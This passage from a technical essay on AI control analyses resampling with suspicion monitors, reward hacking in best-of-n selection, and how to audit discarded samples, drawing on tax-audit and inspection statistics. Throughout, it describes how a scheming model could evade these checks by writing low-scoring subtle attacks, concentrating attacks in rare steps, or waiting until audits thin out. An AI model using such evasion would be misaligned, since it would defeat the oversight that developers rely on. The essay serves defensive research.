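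The base distribution was a set of recordings of people playing, between 380 and 3,835 per game. Carey ranked the recordings by the faulty score and trained small networks to imitate the top fraction. These quantilizers did better at the real task than the maximising programs in all three games. They clearly beat a network that imitated all the recordings only in the hopping game, when they imitated the top 1%, and did somewhat worse than that network in the other two. Imitating every recording corresponds to executing a single sample, so gentle selection avoided the harm of hard selection but usually gained nothing over no selection. The networks and games were tiny by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

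### Other ways to select less hard

Several newer methods keep the ranking but limit its influence. Huang and colleagues, who proved that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking, add a penalty for moving away from the model's ordinary behaviour. They use the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in each action's probability. The best compromise between score and penalty weights each action in proportion to how far its suspicion score is below a cutoff, and gives no weight to actions above the cutoff.

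Suppose low, middle and high scores count as 1, 2 and 3, and the cutoff is 3. A low-scoring action then gets twice the weight of a middle-scoring one, and high-scoring actions never run. With many samples and a model that attacks half the time, attacks run on 25% of steps under Monitor A and 43% under Monitor B. Both rates lie between the limits for choosing at random and for choosing the lowest score.

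Huang and colleagues prove that their method doesn't get worse as the pool grows. But Yu and colleagues, including Adam Block, who also worked on the Huang paper, consider it too conservative in practice. They point out that it struggled to beat plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

Khattar and colleagues tried a softer version of best-of-n, in which a candidate's chance of selection rises exponentially with its score. A parameter β sets how steeply it rises. The choice is purely random when β is zero, and the top-scoring candidate always wins when β is very large. They tested four values of β with 75 candidates, and the table shows the most successful value for each kind of simulator error. With a single candidate, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a constraint in 10.3% of runs.

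| Simulator error | Safe completion, top score | Safe completion, softened | Violations, top score | Violations, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Wrong object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

The improvements are modest and partly reflect picking the best β afterwards. With 600 runs per setting, chance could also account for some of the difference in violations. The best β varied with the kind of error, which a developer would not know in advance. Khattar and colleagues also note that no rule based only on the simulator's predictions can filter out the violations that the simulator misses. A softer rule only makes the system less likely to select them.

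A developer can also limit selection by choosing the pool size carefully. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a procedure that finds the n at which the true quality of the selected output peaks. In experiments, it reduced reward hacking with little extra computation. The paper also proposes drawing a random number of samples, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and taking the top-scoring one. This comes very close to the best possible tradeoff between a high score and staying near the model's ordinary behaviour. By the same argument as before, it multiplies any action's probability by at most the average number of samples.

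HedgeTune needs examples whose true quality is known. For a monitor, that means known attacks, which probably wouldn't include a scheming model's best ones.

The search for the best n may also be harder than Khalaf and colleagues suggest. They state a theorem that as n grows, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, but this cannot hold for every scorer. Suppose that under Monitor B, one honest action in a thousand scored below everything else. For a model that attacks half the time, the share of steps with an attack would fall from 50% to 45% with two samples, rise to 57% with 16, and drop below 1% with 10,000. Quality reverses at most once if the share of honest actions changes direction at most once along the monitor's scale, but a developer would have to check that.

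Yu and colleagues instead lower the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict how the reward model internally represents ordinary answers from the same language model. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on, so its error measures how unusual the answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score.

| Question set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
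|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The wrong answer about Sarah's laundry fell from first place out of 1,000 to 996th. The network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions, but the method also worked on other data. At this pool size, ignoring the reward model altogether gave the best results on the two harder sets. Larger versions of the network predicted the representations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, apparently because they could also predict the representations of unusual answers.

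Such a penalty would help a monitor against attacks that get a low suspicion score because they are strange. It would do little against the attack that shortens how long a system keeps old backups, because that looks like an ordinary change of settings. If the network is trained on the untrusted model's samples, a model that attacks often will also make attacks look ordinary. A developer could train the network on a trusted model's actions instead, but it would then penalise good actions that only the stronger model would produce.

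The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues needs no labels. After at least 32 samples, it fits two bell curves to the scores so far and treats the better-scoring group as correct answers and the other as wrong ones. If the wrong group has the wider spread, it estimates the turnover point from the formula given earlier and stops drawing once the pool reaches that size. With the reward model RAMO, the rule improved accuracy and used far fewer samples on problems where more samples hurt, but it didn't improve accuracy where more samples kept helping.

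A scheming model could break the assumption behind this rule. If its attacks look more innocent than its honest work, the rule labels the attacks as honest and the honest work as attacks. If all its samples are attacks, the two groups may be subtle attacks and crude ones. The rule also requires at least 32 samples, so a developer who draws only four cannot use it.

### When most samples are attacks

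All these methods limit how far the system departs from a base distribution, and the main objection is that this helps only if that distribution is mostly safe. Taylor's example of a base distribution was human behaviour, but in resampling it is the untrusted model's own output. Carey's version of the guarantee depends directly on the base distribution's safety, since a q-quantilizer can have a hidden loss of up to k/q if the base distribution has an average hidden loss of k. Likewise, the cap of n × p reaches 1, and so gives no protection, when the pool has four samples and the model attacks in a quarter of them on average.

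Monitor A's results with four samples show how the choice between the rules changes with the attack rate.

| Attack rate p | Lowest score: attacks run | Lowest score: subtle attacks run | Random accepted: attacks run | Random accepted: subtle attacks run | Random accepted: stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 1.2% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 21.2% | 11.7% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
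| 90% | 76.4% | 28.7% | 72.7% | 18.2% | 9.2% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 34.4% | 87.0% | 21.8% | 13.0% |

When every sample is an attack, the random rule runs fewer subtle attacks, but it still runs some kind of attack on 87% of steps. On the other 13%, it prevents an attack only by stopping, because there is no honest sample to choose.

Extra samples do harm in this case, because each one gives the model another chance to get an attack accepted. With the same threshold and a single sample, the system would stop on 60% of steps instead of 13%. If the model always writes attacks that score low, the monitor accepts them all and the system never stops.

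The developer could draw the samples from a weaker, trusted model. This would make the base distribution safe and the guarantees meaningful, but it would give up the abilities that made the untrusted model worth using. Mixing samples from both models would guarantee that the pool contains an honest action, but the lowest-score rule could still select a subtle attack from the stronger model.

The objection matters less when attacks are rare. If a model attacks in one sample in 1,000, choosing one of four samples can raise the rate to at most four attacks in 1,000 steps, and choosing at random among the samples that Monitor A's threshold accepts raises it to about 1.1. The developer doesn't need to know how well the model hides its attacks, but does need some reason to believe that the attack rate is low.

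Stops can provide evidence about that. Under Monitor A, each of an honest model's samples has a 10% chance of scoring high, so if the samples were independent, all four would score high on only one step in 10,000. For a model that always attacks, all four score high on about one step in eight. Some honest tasks look suspicious however the model carries them out, so a single stop proves little, but frequent stops on routine work would be a serious warning. A system that responds to a stop by drawing more samples until the monitor accepts one loses that warning, along with the protection that stopping provides.

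## Auditing the discarded samples

Frequent stops can be a sign that a model is attacking, but developers can learn much more from the samples the system discards. With four samples per step, the system discards three for every one it executes, and auditing these requires no further sampling. An audit is more thorough and more expensive than scoring by the monitor. For example, an engineer might read a script line by line or run it on an isolated copy of the database to see what it does.

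### What the discarded samples contain

An attack in a discarded sample does no damage, but it is as good a sign of what the model is willing to do as an attack that ran. The model writes all the samples for a step from the same instructions, before the monitor scores any of them, so it can't behave well only in the ones that will be discarded. Discarded samples also come from real work, whereas a model might recognise a staged safety test and behave well during it.

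Selection also pushes conspicuous attacks into the discards. A pool of n samples contains n × p attacks on average. If the system executes an attack with probability a, the other n − 1 samples hold the rest:

share of attacks among discarded samples = (n × p − a) / (n − 1)

Suppose Monitor A, the better of the two example monitors, scores four samples from a model that attacks half the time. On average, the samples include two attacks and the system executes 0.212 attacks, which leaves 1.788 among the three discarded samples. Attacks therefore make up 59.6% of discarded samples and 21.2% of executed ones. If the model attacks 10% of the time, the figures are 12.6% and 2.2%, so an auditor is almost six times as likely to find an attack by reading a discarded sample as by reading an executed one.

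This advantage depends on the monitor. Discards contain a larger share of attacks than fresh samples exactly when the lowest-score rule reduces attacks, because the formula gives a share above p only if a is below p. Monitor B gives low scores to attacks more often than to honest actions. With this monitor and a model that attacks half the time, the advantage disappears because attacks make up about 50% of both the discards and the fresh samples.

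Executed and discarded samples also contain different mixes of attacks. With Monitor A and p at 50%, subtle attacks make up 11.7% of executed actions but 2.8% of discarded samples. Discarded samples are more useful for checking whether the model attacks at all, and executed actions for finding what the monitor misses.

Developers should therefore judge the model by the whole pool, even though only the action with the lowest score runs. In the backup example, a developer who kept only the harmless correction that ran would go on trusting a model that had just tried to steal the customer database.

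Which sample in the pool the auditor reads also matters. The next table assumes four samples per step, a 10% attack rate and an auditor who recognises every attack. The last column keeps Monitor A's treatment of honest actions but assumes the model makes only subtle attacks, all of which score low.

| Sample the auditor reads | Attacks, Monitor A | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Attacks, if all score low |
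|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | 2.2% | 137 | 15.4% |
| Any of the four, at random | 10.0% | 29 | 10.0% |
| A discarded sample, at random | 12.6% | 23 | 8.2% |
| The most suspicious of the four | 23.6% | 12 | 2.6% |

Reading the most suspicious sample is by far the quickest way to expose a model that sometimes attacks crudely, but by far the slowest way to expose one whose attacks are all subtle. Only samples chosen at random from the whole pool reveal attacks at the model's attack rate p regardless of how the monitor scores them, so a developer who wants to estimate p needs to audit at least some samples chosen this way.

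Auditing only the discarded samples can miss almost every attack. Suppose a model attacks in one sample in 1,000, the protocol draws four samples per action, and the monitor rates every attack as less suspicious than every honest action. The protocol then executes an attack whenever the pool contains one, and the discards contain an attack only when the pool contains at least two. About 0.4% of executed actions are attacks, yet 3,000 audits of discarded samples would have a 99% chance of finding none.

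A monitor that is useless for selection can still help direct audits if its high scores are informative. Monitor B's low scores are misleading, but when the model attacks half the time, the sample it rates most suspicious of four is an attack 67% of the time.

### How much a clean record proves

Let r be the share of attacks among the samples that auditors read, and let d be the chance that an auditor recognises an attack. If the audits are independent,

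chance of at least one detection in m audits = 1 − (1 − r × d)^m

For the model that attacks 10% of the time, auditors who recognise every attack they read have a 93% chance of finding at least one in 20 random discarded samples, compared with 36% in 20 executed actions. If they recognise only half of the attacks they read, their chance with the discarded samples falls to 73%.

The developer usually wants to estimate the attack rate, p, from a run of clean audits. The chance of no attack in m random samples is (1 − p)^m, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/m. This gives the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if an event never occurs in m observations, the range from 0 to 3/m is a 95% confidence interval for its rate. If auditors find no attack in 3,000 samples, p is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If they recognise only half of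 all attacks, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30. The guide also cautions that a drug may still have a side effect when no events were detected, and advises reviewers to check how thorough the detection was, how many patients took part and for how long. For an AI model, the thoroughness of detection is d in the formula, and is usually the hardest of these to establish. A developer can estimate d by planting known attacks among the samples and counting how many the auditors catch, though a scheming model's attacks may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

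A limit of 0.1% may or may not be good enough. At that attack rate, 10,000 steps with four samples each would execute about 2 attacks under Monitor A, and about 40 under a monitor that gave every attack the lowest score. Halving the limit takes twice as many clean audits. The total number of samples hardly matters, because 3,000 clean audits support nearly the same limit whether they come from 100,000 samples or 100 million.

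The calculation assumes that the audited samples are independent. They may not be if auditors read all four samples from each of 750 pools. Language models randomise badly, so the model could plausibly attack in every sample on some steps and in none on the others. The 3,000 samples would then amount to only 750 observations, and the limit would be 0.4% of steps. Reading one sample from each of 3,000 pools avoids this problem.

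Attacks may also be concentrated in rare situations. Suppose a model always attacks when it holds the password to a live payment system, which happens on one step in 10,000, and never attacks otherwise. If developers audit 3,000 random steps, there is a 74% chance that they include none of these steps. The limit of 0.1% would be correct as an average over all steps, but on these steps all four samples would be attacks. Auditing just one of them would have exposed the problem. Developers can therefore sample dangerous kinds of step at a higher rate and calculate a limit for each kind, but only for dangers they have thought of.

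Auditors also sometimes mistake honest actions for attacks. If they do this with one honest action in 1,000, then 3,000 audits of an honest model have a 95% chance of producing at least one false accusation. A sample like the one that loosened file permissions more than the backup job required could cause one. A developer could investigate by resampling the same step a hundred more times. If the same flaw keeps appearing in ways that would help an attacker, and a trusted model rarely produces it, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation.

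### Acceptance sampling

Factories and their customers face a similar problem when they can't afford to inspect every item. In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws m items at random from a delivery, called a lot, and accepts the whole lot if at most c of them are defective. Together, m and c determine the probability of accepting a good lot and of accepting a bad one.

| Plan | Accepts a lot with 0.1% defects | Accepts a lot with 1% defects |
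|---|---|---|
| Inspect 300, allow no defects | 74% | 5% |
| Inspect 473, allow one defect | 92% | 5% |

Both plans protect the customer equally well against lots with 1% defects. The plan that allows one defect accepts many more good lots but requires 173 more inspections.

A developer who audits samples can use the same arithmetic but has reason to set the limits differently. A customer can accept one faulty light bulb in a thousand, since it is little evidence that the others are faulty. But a confirmed attack suggests that the model, and therefore every copy of it, has aims its developers would reject, so it makes sense to allow none. Allowing some unconfirmed findings is more reasonable, because some of those will be honest mistakes.

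Acceptance sampling also relies on a random draw from the whole lot. If a supplier knows that the inspector only opens the top layer of each crate, the supplier can put the defects underneath. Auditing only samples with high suspicion scores has the same weakness, because a model can hide its attacks among the low-scoring samples. Many factory plans reduce inspections after a run of good lots, which saves money when quality changes slowly. A scheming model could behave well until audits became rare and then attack, so a developer who reduces audits would need to keep a minimum audit rate.

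### When only the flagged cases get checked

Most organisations check only what looks suspicious. This finds problems with little effort, but it badly distorts estimates of how many problems the first check misses. Medical statisticians call this distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical cancer scan of 500 patients.

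| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

The scan detects about 57% of cancers, but it appears to detect 91% if only patients who had a biopsy are counted. Biopsies found cancer in 55 patients, and the scan had flagged 50 of them. However, doctors took biopsies from three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to include the patients without biopsies gives about 67 cancers with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones.

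Auditing mostly high-scoring samples can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose Monitor A scores 10,000 samples from a model that attacks 10% of the time. It gives high scores to 600 of the 1,000 attacks and to 900 honest actions. If auditors read all 1,500 high-scoring samples and a random 1% of the others, they find the 600 attacks and about 4 more. From the raw counts, the monitor appears to give high scores to 99% of attacks, but the correct figure is 60%. Auditors can correct the estimate by counting each of the 4 attacks as 100, because they read only 1% of the lower-scoring samples.

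But this correction rests on very few cases. If 2 attacks had turned up by chance among the others instead of 4, the corrected figure would be 75%, and with 6 it would be 50%. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the scan's corrected detection rate rises from 57% to 77% if biopsies of patients with normal scans find 2 cancers instead of 5, and to 100% if they find none. They cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because no missed cases had turned up, and one missed case would have lowered that figure to 70%.

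Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening programmes with 5,000 patients and a test whose area under the ROC curve was 0.75. When doctors verified 10% of patients, mostly those with high test results, the corrected area was right on average, but 95% of the simulated studies gave values between 0.58 and 0.86. That is about as imprecise as a study of 100 patients with complete data. When doctors verified the same number of patients but chose them much more evenly, the range narrowed to 0.68–0.82. When they verified nearly everyone in the upper half of test results and almost nobody in the lower half, it widened to 0.55–0.82, even though they checked several times as many patients.

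A developer with a fixed number of audits to allocate would learn a lot about missed attacks by auditing a modest number of low-scoring samples, and little by reading every high-scoring one. The lowest-score rule also picks its actions from the low-scoring samples.

Machine-learning researchers use the term selective labels for a closely related problem, in which someone's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends only if the defendant is released. It also describes a lender whose rule accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom turn out well, so the data can't show whether the rejected applicants would have turned out well too. In medicine, *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that doctors' judgement and limited resources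 determine who gets a diagnostic test, so a prediction program may look better or worse on tested patients than on everyone it would serve.

Under the lowest-score rule, only the lowest-scoring sample is executed, so a developer who judges the monitor by later incidents has evidence only about those actions. A record without incidents can't show whether the rejected actions were dangerous or good work. Auditing the discarded samples provides some of the missing evidence.

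Audits of discarded samples don't fill in the missing data perfectly, because auditors have to judge a discarded action without seeing what it would have done. If an executed action corrupts a database, the developer can find out when the database fails, but an auditor has to spot the same flaw in a discarded action by reading it. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes the medical version of this problem, called differential verification, in which different patients receive different confirming tests, and notes that it can bias the results in either direction. A developer can reduce the difference by auditing executed and discarded samples in the same way, without telling the auditors which is which.

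### What random audits of taxpayers find and miss

Tax authorities have long used random audits to check people who may be hiding something. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) describe an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. They randomly chose half for thorough audits and left the other half unaudited. The next year, randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

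The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the authorities, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income. Earlier audits and threatening letters both significantly affected how much self-reported income people declared, but neither affected income that third parties report.

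An AI agent's own description of what it did is like self-reported income, while a network log that the agent can't edit is like an employer's report. A discarded sample has no such log because it never ran, but auditors can create one by running it in isolation and recording which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. The Danish results suggest that such a record may help auditors more than reading more of the agent's explanations.

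The effect of the letters is harder to reproduce with a model. Taxpayers remember an audit and know they may face another, but a model typically starts each task without memories of earlier tasks. Audits can therefore deter it only if it learns about them from its instructions or training. It might then hide its attacks better instead of making fewer.

American data show how much random audits can miss when people hide things well. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined 105,167 random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the tax years 2006 to 2013. The IRS deliberately included many high earners, with 12,003 from the top 1%. Auditors found that people had failed to report 4.0% of their true income overall, with rates of 4% to 5% for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%.

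The random audits missed most of the unpaid tax owed by the richest Americans, which made them look like the most honest group. The random audits put the extra tax owed by the top 0.01% below 0.05%. Guyton and colleagues checked this against other sources, including the IRS's audits of people it suspects, which covered 17% of the group in an average year. The audits of suspects alone showed that the group owed at least 1.2% more tax, even if everyone else in it had paid in full.

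Offshore bank accounts explain part of the gap. After a crackdown that began in 2008, tens of thousands of people disclosed accounts abroad, and most of them had probably been evading tax. Among people who first reported accounts in tax havens between 2009 and 2011, the IRS had randomly audited 187 before they reported them. Auditors flagged a problem with the reporting of foreign accounts in fewer than 5 of those cases. Most of these audits took place before auditors began specifically checking foreign accounts, but even among the 41 people audited after the checks began, they flagged fewer than 5. The numbers are small, and people whom an audit had already caught wouldn't have appeared among the later disclosures. Still, nearly 7% of the top 0.01% had disclosed accounts, far more than the random audits had suggested.

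Private businesses account for another part. The profits of some American businesses, including S corporations, are taxed as their owners' personal income. Auditors who examined an owner rarely examined the business's own tax return, and they found that owners had failed to report about 5% of income from such businesses. When the IRS audited a random sample of 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004, it found that they had left out 19.5% of their true net income.

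Guyton and colleagues stress that the fault lay with the audit procedures of those years, not with random auditing. The 105,167 audits gave precise estimates of what the auditors could detect, and more audits of the same kind would have made those estimates more precise without correcting them. The same problem arises with AI samples when d is close to zero for the attacks that matter. Three thousand clean audits then put no useful limit on p, and anyone who applies the rule of three on the assumption that auditors catch half of all attacks will be falsely reassured.

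The IRS tries to correct for what its auditors miss with detection controlled estimation, a statistical method that uses the differences in how much auditors find. Official estimates that include this correction put unreported income at 11%, compared with the 4.0% that auditors found. On those figures, ordinary tax auditors detect little more than a third of unreported dollars. A developer could similarly give the same samples to several auditors and see how often they disagree. But the developer would learn little about attacks that all of them miss, and auditors who use the same methods as the monitor are likely to miss the same attacks.

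Guyton and colleagues also suggest why evasion by top earners is so well hidden. In their model, taxpayers can pay a fixed cost, such as the fees for setting up a shell company, to lower the chance of detection. Only people with a lot of tax to evade find this worth paying. High earners also gain more from concealment because the IRS audits them more often. Similarly, more frequent audits could give a scheming model a stronger reason to write attacks that pass an audit, so that crude attacks come only from models that don't know about the audits or can't do better. Concealment may be much easier for a scheming model than for a taxpayer, since it might take only some extra reasoning.

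### Random inspections against targeted ones

Random audits are good for measuring, but they can be a poor way to find the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an environmental regulator in India. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random.

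Compliance in that group rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. Duflo and colleagues used the data to estimate a model of how the regulator picks its targets. Half of the factories received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations with this model, targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment did not measure this ratio directly, but the ratio fits the finding that the random inspections achieved little.

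The regulator nevertheless had poor information about pollution. Weak signals can evidently be good enough to direct inspections, which is consistent with the figures for the two example monitors.

The comparison fails in two ways. A factory inspector wants to reduce pollution, so it makes sense to concentrate on the dirtiest factories, which cause much of it. An auditor of discarded samples wants to know whether the model attacks, and a subtle attack shows this as well as a crude one but is more dangerous when executed. A factory's smoke is also hard to disguise from one week to the next, whereas a scheming model may be able to avoid whatever the monitor looks for. Auditors who target suspicious samples then end up reviewing honest ones that look odd, as in the earlier table, where the most suspicious sample was an attack only 2.6% of the time.

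A developer therefore has reason to run both targeted and random audits, as the IRS does. Comparing the two can also show what each one misses. Guyton and colleagues relied partly on such a comparison to show that the IRS's random audits were missing tax evasion by the highest earners.

A developer can also return the model to the same step and draw another hundred samples without executing any of them, which tax offices and factory inspectors have no way to do. If the model attacks in 2% of samples on that step and the samples are independent, there is an 87% chance that a hundred of them include at least one attack. Extra samples cost far less than audits, so a developer could have the monitor score all of them and send only a few to the auditors, some for their high scores and some at random. If the model attacks on every sample of a rare step, the extra samples add nothing, and the money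 is better spent on examining more kinds of step.
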